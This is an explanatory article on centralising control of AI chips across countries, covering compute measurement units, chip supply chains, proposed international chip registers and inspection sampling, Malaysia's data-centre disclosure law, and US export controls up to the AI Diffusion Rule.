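# Centralised control of AI compute across countries: registers, export controls and shared authorities

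## What it means to centralise control over AI compute

AI compute is the processing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. For the largest systems, it comes from specialised chips in data centres, which are spread across many countries and have many owners. To centralise control over AI compute means to give one authority power over those chips across borders. That authority might keep a record of the chips, decide who may have them, or hold them itself. The United States already exercises some control of this kind by requiring licences for exports of the most powerful chips to China and some other countries, citing national security. An international register of chips and a treaty that would gather them in monitored centres exist only as proposals.

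Much of the thinking behind the proposals goes back to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a report by nineteen researchers from universities, research institutes and the AI company OpenAI. The report acknowledges that Tim Hwang had drawn attention to the role of hardware in 2018, but it was the first full statement of the idea that governments could govern AI by governing the chips.

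### Chips, clusters and rented computing

An AI chip here means a data-centre processor that performs very large numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. The standard example is the H100, from the American company Nvidia. Most such chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to render images. Games consoles also contain GPUs, but Sastry and colleagues would exclude those from controls. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that took part in their report, estimates that the data-centre AI chips they would target made up less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips in 2022.

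One chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so developers link thousands of them with fast networking into a cluster that works as a single system. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking and cooling. The building that houses a large cluster can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars.

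A developer can buy its own chips or, more commonly, rent them by sending programs and data over a network to a data centre run by a cloud company. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes estimates of the world's AI hardware, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. The chips and the model therefore often belong to different companies, sometimes in different countries, which complicates nearly every scheme for controlling either.

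### Units of measurement

Rules about compute need units, and a common one is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. This is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. An H100 can reach about 989.5 trillion FLOP per second when it works with 16-bit numbers, or roughly 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a day at full speed. Real workloads never reach that maximum. If a developer ran 10,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the training run would use about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

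American export rules measure the chip and not the run. Their unit is total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, introduced in October 2023:

TPP = peak operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest product of speed and bit length. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, an article from a data-centre services company, gives the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's H200 as 989.5 trillion operations per second. The H100 has less memory than the H200 but the same arithmetic speed, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,800. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the speed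 and halves the bit length, so the product is the same.

Total processing performance (TPP) replaced an earlier unit, "bits × TOPS" (trillions of operations per second), after exporters complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) acknowledged the ambiguity and set objective criteria for the calculation. Since January 2026, a chip with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second can qualify for case-by-case review when the buyer is in China, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). TPP describes a single chip. For a shipment, licence applicants must state the aggregate TPP, which is the sum over all the chips in it, according to the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile. A thousand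 H100s, for example, have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million.

Researchers comparing whole companies or countries mostly count compute in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. TPP would usually give similar ratios, because a chip's speed tends to double when the bit length halves. Both units are based on chips' specifications, and Epoch calls H100-equivalents an imperfect proxy for performance in use.

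### Who designs, makes and owns the chips

Nvidia is the leading AI chip designer. It supplied about 65.5 per cent of the computing power that the five largest designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, or 2.96 million H100-equivalents, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. Google came second with 976,000, about 22 per cent. The American companies AMD and Amazon had around 5 per cent each, and Huawei, the only Chinese company among the five, had 3 per cent. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share above 90 per cent in 2024, but they counted only data-centre GPUs, which excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres.

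Nvidia designs its chips but has most of them made by TSMC in Taiwan, which took 72.5 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 per cent and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC 5.4 per cent. Those shares cover every kind of chip, including parts for televisions, so they probably understate TSMC's share of advanced chipmaking. In 2020 it had about 90 per cent of contract production in the most advanced classes. TSMC in turn depends on machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes them.

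Ownership of the finished chips is less concentrated, but its concentration is rising. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Manufacturers had by then sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. These estimates draw on company accounts, analysts and press reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* records which companies own the chips but does not yet estimate which countries the chips are in, a gap that matters a great deal for any international scheme. Its figure for Chinese customers also excludes smuggled chips.

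### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that governing AI through compute is easier than governing it through the other inputs to an AI system, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Their reasons are that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that very few companies can produce it.

Large compute clusters are detectable because they need so much power, cooling and floor space. Most big data centres are probably easy to find on satellite images. According to one paper, some owners could hide one underground or inside another industrial site, though nobody had yet shown this for an AI supercomputer. A bigger problem is that satellite images show nothing about the models inside a building. Somebody at the data centre has to report what its customers are doing, which raises privacy questions.

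In economics, a good is excludable if its holder can keep other people from using it. Whoever has a chip can disconnect it from the network or the power supply, and while one user occupies it, no one else can use the same capacity. By contrast, anyone can easily copy a published algorithm, and nobody can recall the copies. The report's example is the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

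Quantifiability is the simplest of the properties. Inspectors can count chips, and each model has a published speed and memory, so a regulator can set a threshold and check it. Nobody can do this for talent. (Citation counts are a poor guide to what a scientist can build.)

The concentrated supply chain makes chips easier to count or withhold, because an authority can start with a handful of companies. New suppliers cannot appear quickly either, because ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. The Leverhulme Centre compares the chip supply chain with nuclear technology. Some steps in the chip supply chain have between one and three manufacturers, while each of the sensitive products on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59.

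Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties and no other input "high" on any. The ratings are their own judgement, and they are relative, so compute can be easier to control than algorithms and still be hard to control. Supply chain concentration is the property with the firmest evidence, but they acknowledge that it could change. They disagreed about which policies were desirable and listed the concentration of power among the risks. Critics have since questioned whether control of chips gives control of AI at all.

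### Information, permission and possession

One of the three things an authority can centralise is information about which chips exist, who has them and where they are. An international chip register, one of the policies that Sastry and colleagues sketch, would centralise only this information. Its keeper could see that a shipment was going to the wrong country but would have no power to stop it.

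Control over compute can mean the power to grant or refuse permission, either to obtain chips or to use them. An export licence is permission to obtain them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on chips for China, sets out how readily the US government will grant one. A government that approves a sale may still have no say over what the buyer later runs on the chips or whom the buyer rents them to. Sastry and colleagues discuss a technical way to require permission for use, in which a risky training run could start only if several parties agreed to unlock the chips.

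Possession means having the chips in one's own building and controlling the network and power supply. It usually brings much of the other two with it, since a cloud company can see who its customers are and can turn them away. The most ambitious proposals would centralise possession, for example through a computing centre that several states own jointly. The party that possesses the chips need not be their legal owner. Under some treaty proposals, companies would move their chips to monitored sites and still own them.

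The power to license chips is weak without information about where they went, because the licensing office cannot tell whether anyone kept to the licence. An authority that can only collect this information is still useful, since other authorities can act on it.

Control also differs by who holds it, which could be a single state, a coalition or an international body. A single state can act beyond its borders if companies in the supply chain fall under its laws, as the United States does now. It does not need the consent of the countries affected, so it can impose controls quickly, but those countries may resent them. A coalition would bring together several states that host the bottlenecks. The United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands could control much of the supply chain together because they are home to Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Coalition members would agree to limits on themselves and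 constrain outsiders by refusing to sell to them. An international body would need the consent of the states it supervises, presumably including China, and inspectors or some other way to check on them. In the nuclear field, the Nuclear Suppliers Group is a coalition of sellers, and the International Atomic Energy Agency is an international body that inspects states that have agreed to inspection.

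### A data centre in Malaysia

Different parties can hold these kinds of control over the same chips. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, arranged to use a cluster of about 36,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Malaysia. A company called Aolani Cloud would formally own and operate the cluster, which would cost around $2.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, which draws on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. Aolani had been leasing servers with H100s, an older generation of Nvidia chip, to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Nvidia considered the arrangement lawful because, in its view, the export rules deliberately allowed clouds outside the controlled countries.

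Aolani, then, would possess the chips, and it said that its customers neither own them nor have any claim on them. Even this is less certain than it seems, because Aolani told the *Journal* that it was operating with roughly $100 million worth of hardware, 4% of the planned sum, and it was not clear who was paying for the rest.

American export rules governed the supply of the chips to Malaysia, and Malaysia had a say over their departure. The Star's *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access* (2025) reports that Malaysia has required permits since July 2025 for the export, trans-shipment and transit of high-performance American chips. Only a month earlier, its trade ministry had said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law, according to Fortune (2025). Neither the American rules, as Nvidia read them, nor the Malaysian permits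 covered using the chips within Malaysia, which was what ByteDance wanted to do. Focus Malaysia's *US AI chip curbs cloud data centre boom, but Malaysia holds firm* reports that on 31 May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that its licensing applied to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, including through foreign subsidiaries. That would cover a ByteDance subsidiary that bought chips in Malaysia, but renting them from Aolani involved no transfer of chips.

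Information was the most scattered. Malaysia's trade minister said in March 2025 that the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips arriving there, so that servers would reach their intended data centres (Fortune, 2025). Such monitoring can confirm that a server has reached the right building but can't identify a customer using it remotely, so both governments would have to ask Aolani who the customer is.

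## Registers of chips and their owners

A chip register would show both governments that Aolani held the chips in the Malaysian cluster, and a more ambitious one would also show that ByteDance was renting them. No register covers the whole world, but three proposals describe in some detail how one could work.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model, proposes a "chip owner directory" as part of a system for checking that AI developers keep to agreed rules on training. OHGOOD (the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database) is a proposed international non-profit whose main job would be to run the register. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a global registry of chip supply as part of a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that governments could use to halt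 very large training runs. One of its eight authors works for PauseAI, which campaigns for such a halt. Several longer plans for international control also begin with a register.

### From the factory to scrapping

The keeper of a register first has to decide which chips belong on it. Shavit would list specialised data-centre chips and leave out gaming cards. OHGOOD would list any chip that could feasibly do a significant part of the work of training a high-risk model, which leaves some cases unclear. The keeper could include a chip when in doubt, since deleting an entry later is much easier than tracing a chip that nobody registered. But a longer list places duties on more companies, which makes agreement harder to reach. If the limit is precise, manufacturers can design a product to fall just below it, as Nvidia did with the H800 and H20 when the United States restricted exports to China.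 Al Ramiah and colleagues would base the limit on standard benchmarks such as MLPerf, which measure how fast hardware performs real AI tasks. These benchmarks are closer to what regulators care about than total processing performance (TPP), but anyone can calculate a chip's TPP from its specification, and exporters already have to.

Registration would start at the factory. As of 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, which efficient AI training needs. An international body could monitor the key machines in those plants by video and count the wafers (discs of silicon that each carry many chips) that come out. Other companies then cut and package the wafers. Because these companies outnumber the chipmakers, every holder would have to account for what it received, and the last holder would be responsible for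 anything that disappeared. A directory would then link each chip's identification number to the name of its final owner.

Most manufacturers already give their chips serial numbers, but these are of little use if a smuggler can remove them or copy them onto other chips. OHGOOD therefore favours an identifier that is hard to remove, hard to forge and readable by software. A small secure component holding a secret key unique to the chip could provide this. The chip uses the key to sign a message, and anyone who checks the signature can tell which chip produced it. Such a component costs less than a dollar as a separate part, while an AI chip retails for more than $40,000. But it would have to be on the same piece of silicon as the AI chip, or someone could move it to another chip.

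When an owner sells a chip, both parties would normally report the sale, within about seven days under OHGOOD. The buyer's confirmation is essential, because a seller could otherwise claim to have sold chips it still had. The register's staff would check a company's identity once, when it opened an account, and the company would have to declare its ultimate owners so that nobody could buy through a shell company. Someone who buys a graphics card for games would not need an account. The shop would report a sale to a low-risk buyer and give an order number, which investigators could follow up if the card later turned up in a training cluster.

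Rented chips are harder to record. Since leading developers rent most of their hardware, a list of owners would consist mostly of cloud companies and would not show who was training models. OHGOOD would treat a rental as a temporary transfer and have the cloud company report it, again within about a week. Some customers rent by the hour, so software would have to file these reports automatically. Shavit's directory names only the owner, and inspectors would learn about the training from records stored on the chip. Al Ramiah and colleagues would require cloud companies to verify any customer whose use exceeds a set amount of compute and to ask what the project is for.

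The last entry for a chip records that it was destroyed, lost or stolen. An owner who wants to hide chips has a reason to falsely report this. Both Shavit and the OHGOOD proposal call for an investigation if a large number of chips disappear at once. This should be rare, since used AI chips are valuable and most owners would rather sell them than scrap them. Intelligence agencies may be an exception, because security rules can require them to destroy anything with memory in it. Chips could also be removed from the register while they still work, once they are too slow to matter.

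### Who keeps the list

The designs differ most in what they are for, and this affects who would report and who could read the result.

| | Shavit's directory | OHGOOD | Registry of Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper | A consortium of governments | An international non-profit | An international technical body |
| Purpose | Choosing chips to inspect | Making control of chips visible | Watching supply and enforcing a halt |
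| Who reports | Chip plants and each later holder | Manufacturers, then buyers and sellers | Chip designers, plants and suppliers |
| Rented chips | No entry | Entered as temporary transfers | Separate checks on cloud customers |
| Who can read it | Governments that check on training | Everyone, unless there is reason to restrict it | National regulators |

The registry in the last column records how many chips a company makes, their specifications and who buys them. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a second database to track each chip after its first sale, holding its serial number, past owners, location and declared use. Software would check each chip's reported activity against its entry and raise an alarm if, for instance, a chip registered to one laboratory began reporting from another region. Together, the two databases do roughly what Shavit's directory does, but with more information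 about use.

None of these bodies would have police powers, so companies need some reason to report. Al Ramiah and colleagues rely on governments, which could fine a company, take away its export privileges or cut it off from suppliers. OHGOOD offers a method that would not need a treaty. The manufacturer would pay a refundable deposit of, say, 5 per cent of the chip's price, and the register would return it to whoever owned the chip in five annual instalments. On a $40,000 chip the deposit is $2,000, so the registered owner would get $400 a year. An unclaimed instalment would alert the register to a chip that might have changed hands without a report. The scheme's advantage is that only a few manufacturers need to cooperate. But $400 a year is a weak incentive for a smuggler who can resell the chip at a large premium, and the deposits on 10,000 chips would tie up $20 million, which a new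 company would find harder to raise than Microsoft would.

### How many chips an inspector has to check

Some owners will forget to report a sale or lie about one, so inspectors have to check the register against the chips. In Shavit's procedure, the inspector picks serial numbers at random and asks the owner to produce those chips. The inspector can visit the data centre, or the owner can remove the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site. If the number on the chip matches, the owner still has it. The inspector also looks for physical damage, since most ways of tampering with a chip's security leave traces.

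A fairly small sample can reveal a large gap. Suppose that a register lists 10,000 chips and that 100 of them, or 1 per cent, are missing. Each random pick has a 99 per cent chance of landing on a chip that is still there. The chance that *n* picks turn up at least one missing chip is then about

P = 1 − 0.99^n

With 10 picks, the chance of finding something wrong is 1 − 0.904, or just under 10 per cent. With 300 picks, it is 1 − 0.049, or about 95 per cent. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so checking 300 would take less than four months.

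The size of the register hardly affects this result. If 1 per cent of a million chips were missing, checking 300 at random would still find at least one missing chip about 95 per cent of the time. The number of missing chips matters more for safety than the percentage, though, because a training run of a given size needs a certain amount of hardware. If 100 of the million chips were missing, an inspector would need to check about 29,500 for the same chance of finding one. Sampling is therefore a good way to expose a company that has sold a noticeable part of its stock, but it is likely to miss a small theft from a very large one.

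Shavit's own calculation concerns a more difficult task, which is to catch a forbidden training run on chips that the owner has kept. It assumes that each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model in its memory. To have a probability *p* of finding at least one incriminating fingerprint, inspectors must check *s* chips in each monitoring period, where

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × (Tm / T)

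H is the size of the run in FLOP, *a* the number of FLOP one chip can do in a day, T the length of the run in days and C the number of chips the owner has. H/aTC is therefore the share of the owner's chips the run needs. Each chip saves *f* fingerprints a day on average, and Tm is the length of the monitoring period. The second bracket is therefore the chance that a chip in the run saved at least one fingerprint during that period. Fingerprints from the part of the run below the legal limit don't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped there, so the guarantee covers only runs that reach twice the limit.

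With a monitoring period of 30 days and one fingerprint every ten days, the second bracket is 1 − e^(−3), or 95 per cent. If the limit is about 10^25 FLOP, a year-long run of that size would occupy 314 H100s at full speed. For an owner with 100,000 H100s, that is 0.3 per cent of the stock, and inspectors would have to check 771 chips a year for a 90 per cent chance of catching the run. For a run about thirteen times as large, 60 checks would be enough. For one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, they would need around 24,000. Inspection is therefore practical for enforcing rules about the very largest models, but not about small ones.

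Shavit estimated that the whole world would need 232,000 checks a year and 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, or 30 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and were shipping roughly 4.5 million more each quarter, so the world's stock has probably passed Shavit's assumption already. If the limit stays the same, the number of inspectors needed grows in proportion to the stock, so a few hundred may still be the right order of magnitude but will soon be too few.

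Inspectors draw their samples from the register, so sampling cannot find a chip that was never listed. This is why so much of the designs is devoted to counting chips at the factory. A register that starts late is also less reliable, because many chips will already be in use. Shavit conceded in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use and that governments might be unable to locate many of them. A register that opened now would have to rely on the owners of millions of chips to come forward, or on inspectors to find the chips by visiting data centres.

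### Confidentiality

A competitor could use a complete register to see how many chips a developer had bought or rented, and when. A thief could compare the dates of transfers with public ship and aircraft tracking to find valuable cargo. Governments would also hesitate to publish the locations of secure sites, which an enemy could attack or sabotage.

One reply is to restrict who can read the register. The OHGOOD proposal describes four degrees of openness. Each state might see only the chips on its own territory, or all members of a treaty might see everything. The keeper could also admit approved outsiders, much as census offices let vetted researchers use confidential data, or it could publish the whole register. OHGOOD would start from full publication, because this makes dangerous activity harder to hide, and would withhold or delay only the most sensitive details. The International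 Atomic Energy Agency already publishes the locations of member states' reactors. Reactors are not a very close comparison, because they stay in one place for decades and their locations reveal little about anyone's business plans. The agency's accounting for nuclear material may be a better model for chips. Each state keeps its own register of the material and shares data with the agency, so no central body has to hold all the originals.

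Shavit had to answer a stronger form of the objection, because inspectors in that system need to find out what a developer trained. The developer would first hand over only hashes of its training records. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Anyone with the file can recompute the hash, but nobody can use the hash to reconstruct the file. Later, the developer would load the full records onto a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Software there would confirm that the records match the hashes, repeat short stretches of the training to check that the records are genuine, and test whether the model broke any rule. The inspector would learn the results of these tests without seeing the data.

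Shavit warned that such clusters "may prove quite challenging" to maintain, and checking whether the records were genuine was an unsolved research problem. Other researchers had already found ways to fool the existing methods. A plain register of owners needs neither the clusters nor the checks. Tax offices and customs services already hold comparable secrets, and restricting access to the register would meet most of the objection about secrecy. This argument is less convincing for rentals, because the register would contain a running record of who was using how much compute, which cloud companies have often promised their customers not to disclose.

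### American reporting duties before 2026

For a little over a year, the United States had a policy that would have produced a partial register. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, instructed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Until the department chose its own threshold, the requirement applied to clusters in a single data centre with fast internal networking and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed, or half as many at 8 bits. The Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s that Sastry and colleagues used as an example would have been exempt.

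The threshold was so high that almost no one had to report. The reports would not have helped against smuggling, because they covered clusters rather than individual chips. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had finalised the rule.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department separately proposed that American cloud companies should verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The main legal basis was Executive Order 13984 of 2021, which dealt with foreign hackers who rent American servers. The department had not adopted this rule either when the Biden administration ended, and Al Ramiah and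 colleagues still described it as a proposal in September 2025. They saw it as a precedent for know-your-customer checks on AI compute, which they modelled on those in banking. Banks that fail to check their customers properly can face severe penalties, such as the $1.3 billion fine the US Treasury imposed on TD Bank in 2024. Monthly reports to the bureau began only with the American rule of November 2026 on rented computing power.

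### Malaysia's attempt

Malaysia is trying to find out which chips it already has. On 12 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced a law that would make data centres disclose how much electricity they use and how many GPUs they import. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* reports that they would also have to give their locations and name their operators and largest cloud customers. The government wants to monitor each data centre throughout its life, whereas before it mainly reviewed the application to build one. At the time of the announcement it had approved 117 projects, 55 of which were operating.

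Johari explained that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs legally and then shipped them abroad. The permits that Malaysia introduced in July 2025 should have made this difficult. Evertiq's *Malaysia imposes trade permits for AI chips of US origin* (2025) reports that exporters must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. But the permits do not cover imports, so the authorities have no list of arrivals to compare with departures and cannot use one to detect chips exported without a permit.

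The new law would only partly fill that gap. Johari later told a Malaysian newspaper that operators would have to declare only the GPUs that fall under American export controls (The Straits Times, *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, 2026). Huawei chips and Nvidia chips too weak for the controls would presumably stay off the list. This makes sense if the aim is to satisfy Washington, and it limits the burden on operators, but a change in American regulations would then change what Malaysia's record contains. The Digital Ministry does not expect to bring its data-centre bill to Parliament until 2027.

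Even a willing operator may not know the answers. Many data centres offer colocation, in which the landlord provides the building, power and cooling, and the tenant brings its own servers. Speedmatrix, a company under investigation in Malaysia over suspected diversion of chips to China, was a tenant that brought its own servers and AI chips, as the Malaysian technology site Lowyat.NET reports in *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners*. A tenant may in turn rent the servers to a customer over the network, and that customer may be acting for somebody else. The landlord has a contract with the tenant and can measure its electricity use, but usually has no access to the servers and no dealings with the people who use them. According to The Straits Times, Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said that most operators had also signed confidentiality agreements with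 their clients and that nobody had previously required them to disclose such information. He recommended a secure reporting channel so that the government could identify the relevant sites without exposing trade secrets.

A site's electricity use gives only a rough indication of how many chips it holds. According to Tom's Hardware, an H100 or H200 has a rated power of 700 watts and the newer B200 1,000 watts, but neither necessarily draws that much in use. Processors, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling also draw power. A site that draws 10 megawatts and contains only H100 servers, each rated at 10.2 kilowatts for eight chips, has about 5,200 H100s if cooling and other overheads add 50 per cent to the servers' consumption. If they add 20 per cent, it has about 6,500. With the same 20 per cent overhead but servers running at 70 per cent of their rated power, the figure rises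 to about 9,300. An operator could therefore lose thousands of chips without the meter reading looking wrong.

Meter readings can still expose crude cases. Ten thousand H100s at full power need 7 megawatts for the chips alone, so if a company imports that many and its site never draws more than 1 megawatt, the authorities have good reason to ask where the chips are. The company could reply that they are still in their boxes, which might be true because months can pass between import and installation. Someone would have to open the boxes to check. Johari did not say whether operators would have to report models and serial numbers or whether officials would inspect the sites. The random checks Shavit describes would require both. If operators declare only a total, they could replace missing chips with older ones and still show an inspector the right number.

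By late November the ministry was still collecting information about data centres' Chinese customers. It was also waiting for Washington to clarify the new American requirements before officially notifying all 117 approved projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). On 1 December Johari told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he had asked the United States for a list of the importing companies. Officials would use the list to create entries in a public registry and then monitor whether the equipment left the country. Johari also asked how Washington expected Malaysia to enforce the restrictions without such a list, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced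 Nvidia chips*.

This was 20 months after the United States, by the previous trade minister's account, had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. The delay suggests that an importing country struggles to build a register alone, even with a strong reason to, and supports starting with the manufacturer. Nvidia knows whom it sold to, though a list of its customers would not reveal later resales. The United States will have better information about new shipments, because since November it has required a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, and applicants must state who will receive them.

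## Export licences as control by one state

Malaysia asked Washington who was importing Nvidia chips into Malaysia because Washington decides who may buy them, through export licences. The licence requirement can apply to a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan, a Singapore distributor sells and a Malaysian data centre installs, even if the chip never passes through the United States.

### How a licence reaches chips abroad

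The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a control list that gives each kind of product a code. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them have 4A090. The entries define chips mainly by performance, so they cover any chip above the threshold, whoever designed it. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends mostly on the destination, but exporters also need one to supply companies and institutions on the bureau's blacklist, the Entity List, wherever those recipients are. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bureau added seven South-East Asian companies to this list on 23 November 2026. One was Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

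Applicants tell the bureau what they want to ship, how much and to whom, and officials follow a published review policy. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason for an exception. In case-by-case review, they start from neither presumption. They can also attach conditions, for example that the buyer must not pass the chips to a military user.

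American rules still apply after the first sale. If a Malaysian company sends a controlled server to China, this is a "reexport", and the company needs an American licence. Handing the server to another company inside Malaysia can count as an "in-country transfer" and also require a licence. The United States cannot easily punish a company in Kuala Lumpur, but it can cut the company off from future American supplies. That is probably the more serious threat to a data-centre operator that needs new Nvidia chips every few years.

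The foreign direct product rule applies American export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology. It covers a chip that goes straight from a Taiwanese factory to a Chinese buyer, which an ordinary export rule would miss. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) contains the version for AI chips, which has two alternative tests. A chip meets the first if it is the direct product of listed American technology or software, such as a design program. It meets the second if the factory that made it, or a major component of that factory, is itself the direct product of listed American technology or software, so one important machine can be enough. Practically every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment, so the second test reaches chips that a foreign company designed and a foreign factory made.

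The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that there are several foreign direct product rules, each for a specific combination of products, destinations, users or uses. A product that meets one of the tests is therefore not always covered. The United States used one of these rules in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. In October 2022 it added two more, for advanced computing products and for supercomputers, and widened the one that covers companies on the Entity List.

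### The thresholds of 2022 and 2023

The controls of October 2022 were the first to single out AI chips. The bureau feared that China would use such chips to modernise its armed forces, to design and test weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to run mass surveillance. Exporters needed a licence to send China any chip that had a performance of at least 4,800 in the old unit, "bits × TOPS", and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, the standard AI chip of the time, met both conditions, with a performance of about 4,990 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

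The second condition targeted large training clusters, whose chips constantly exchange data. Nvidia easily avoided it by reducing the link speed of its chips to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and, later, the H800. Both kept the arithmetic speed of the original chips.

In October 2023 the bureau removed the link condition. Any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, so the H800, at about 15,800, was far over the limit. A buyer could still have assembled the same computing power from a larger number of weaker chips. To prevent this, the bureau added a second measure:

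performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

A chip that is fast for its size has a high density. A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. A lower band covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. For chips in this band, an exporter could notify the bureau at least 25 days in advance instead of applying for an ordinary licence.

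Nvidia responded with the H20. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or about 2,370, just under 2,400. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, just under 3.2. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory is faster. Memory often limits how quickly a trained model can produce text, so the H20 was good for running models despite being poor for training them. The 2023 thresholds did not take memory into account. In December 2024 the bureau began controlling fast memory sold as a separate component, which Chinese companies needed for their own AI chips, but this did not affect the H20.

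Chinese buyers could obtain chips through third countries, so the 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needed a licence wherever it was. Malaysia was not on the list, which is partly why so many data centres with Nvidia chips could open there.

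Each new threshold closed the gap that Nvidia had used but left the company free to optimise whatever the new formula omitted. The controls still had some effect, since the H20 was a much worse training chip than the H800, which was somewhat worse than the H100.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, the Biden administration went much further with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. It required a licence to send an advanced AI chip anywhere in the world, extended the foreign direct product rule to match, and sorted all countries into three groups.

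The most favoured group consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. An exception allowed a company based in one of these places to receive the chips there without a licence. The company had to sign a certificate promising, among other things, not to rent the chips to outsiders for training the most powerful models.

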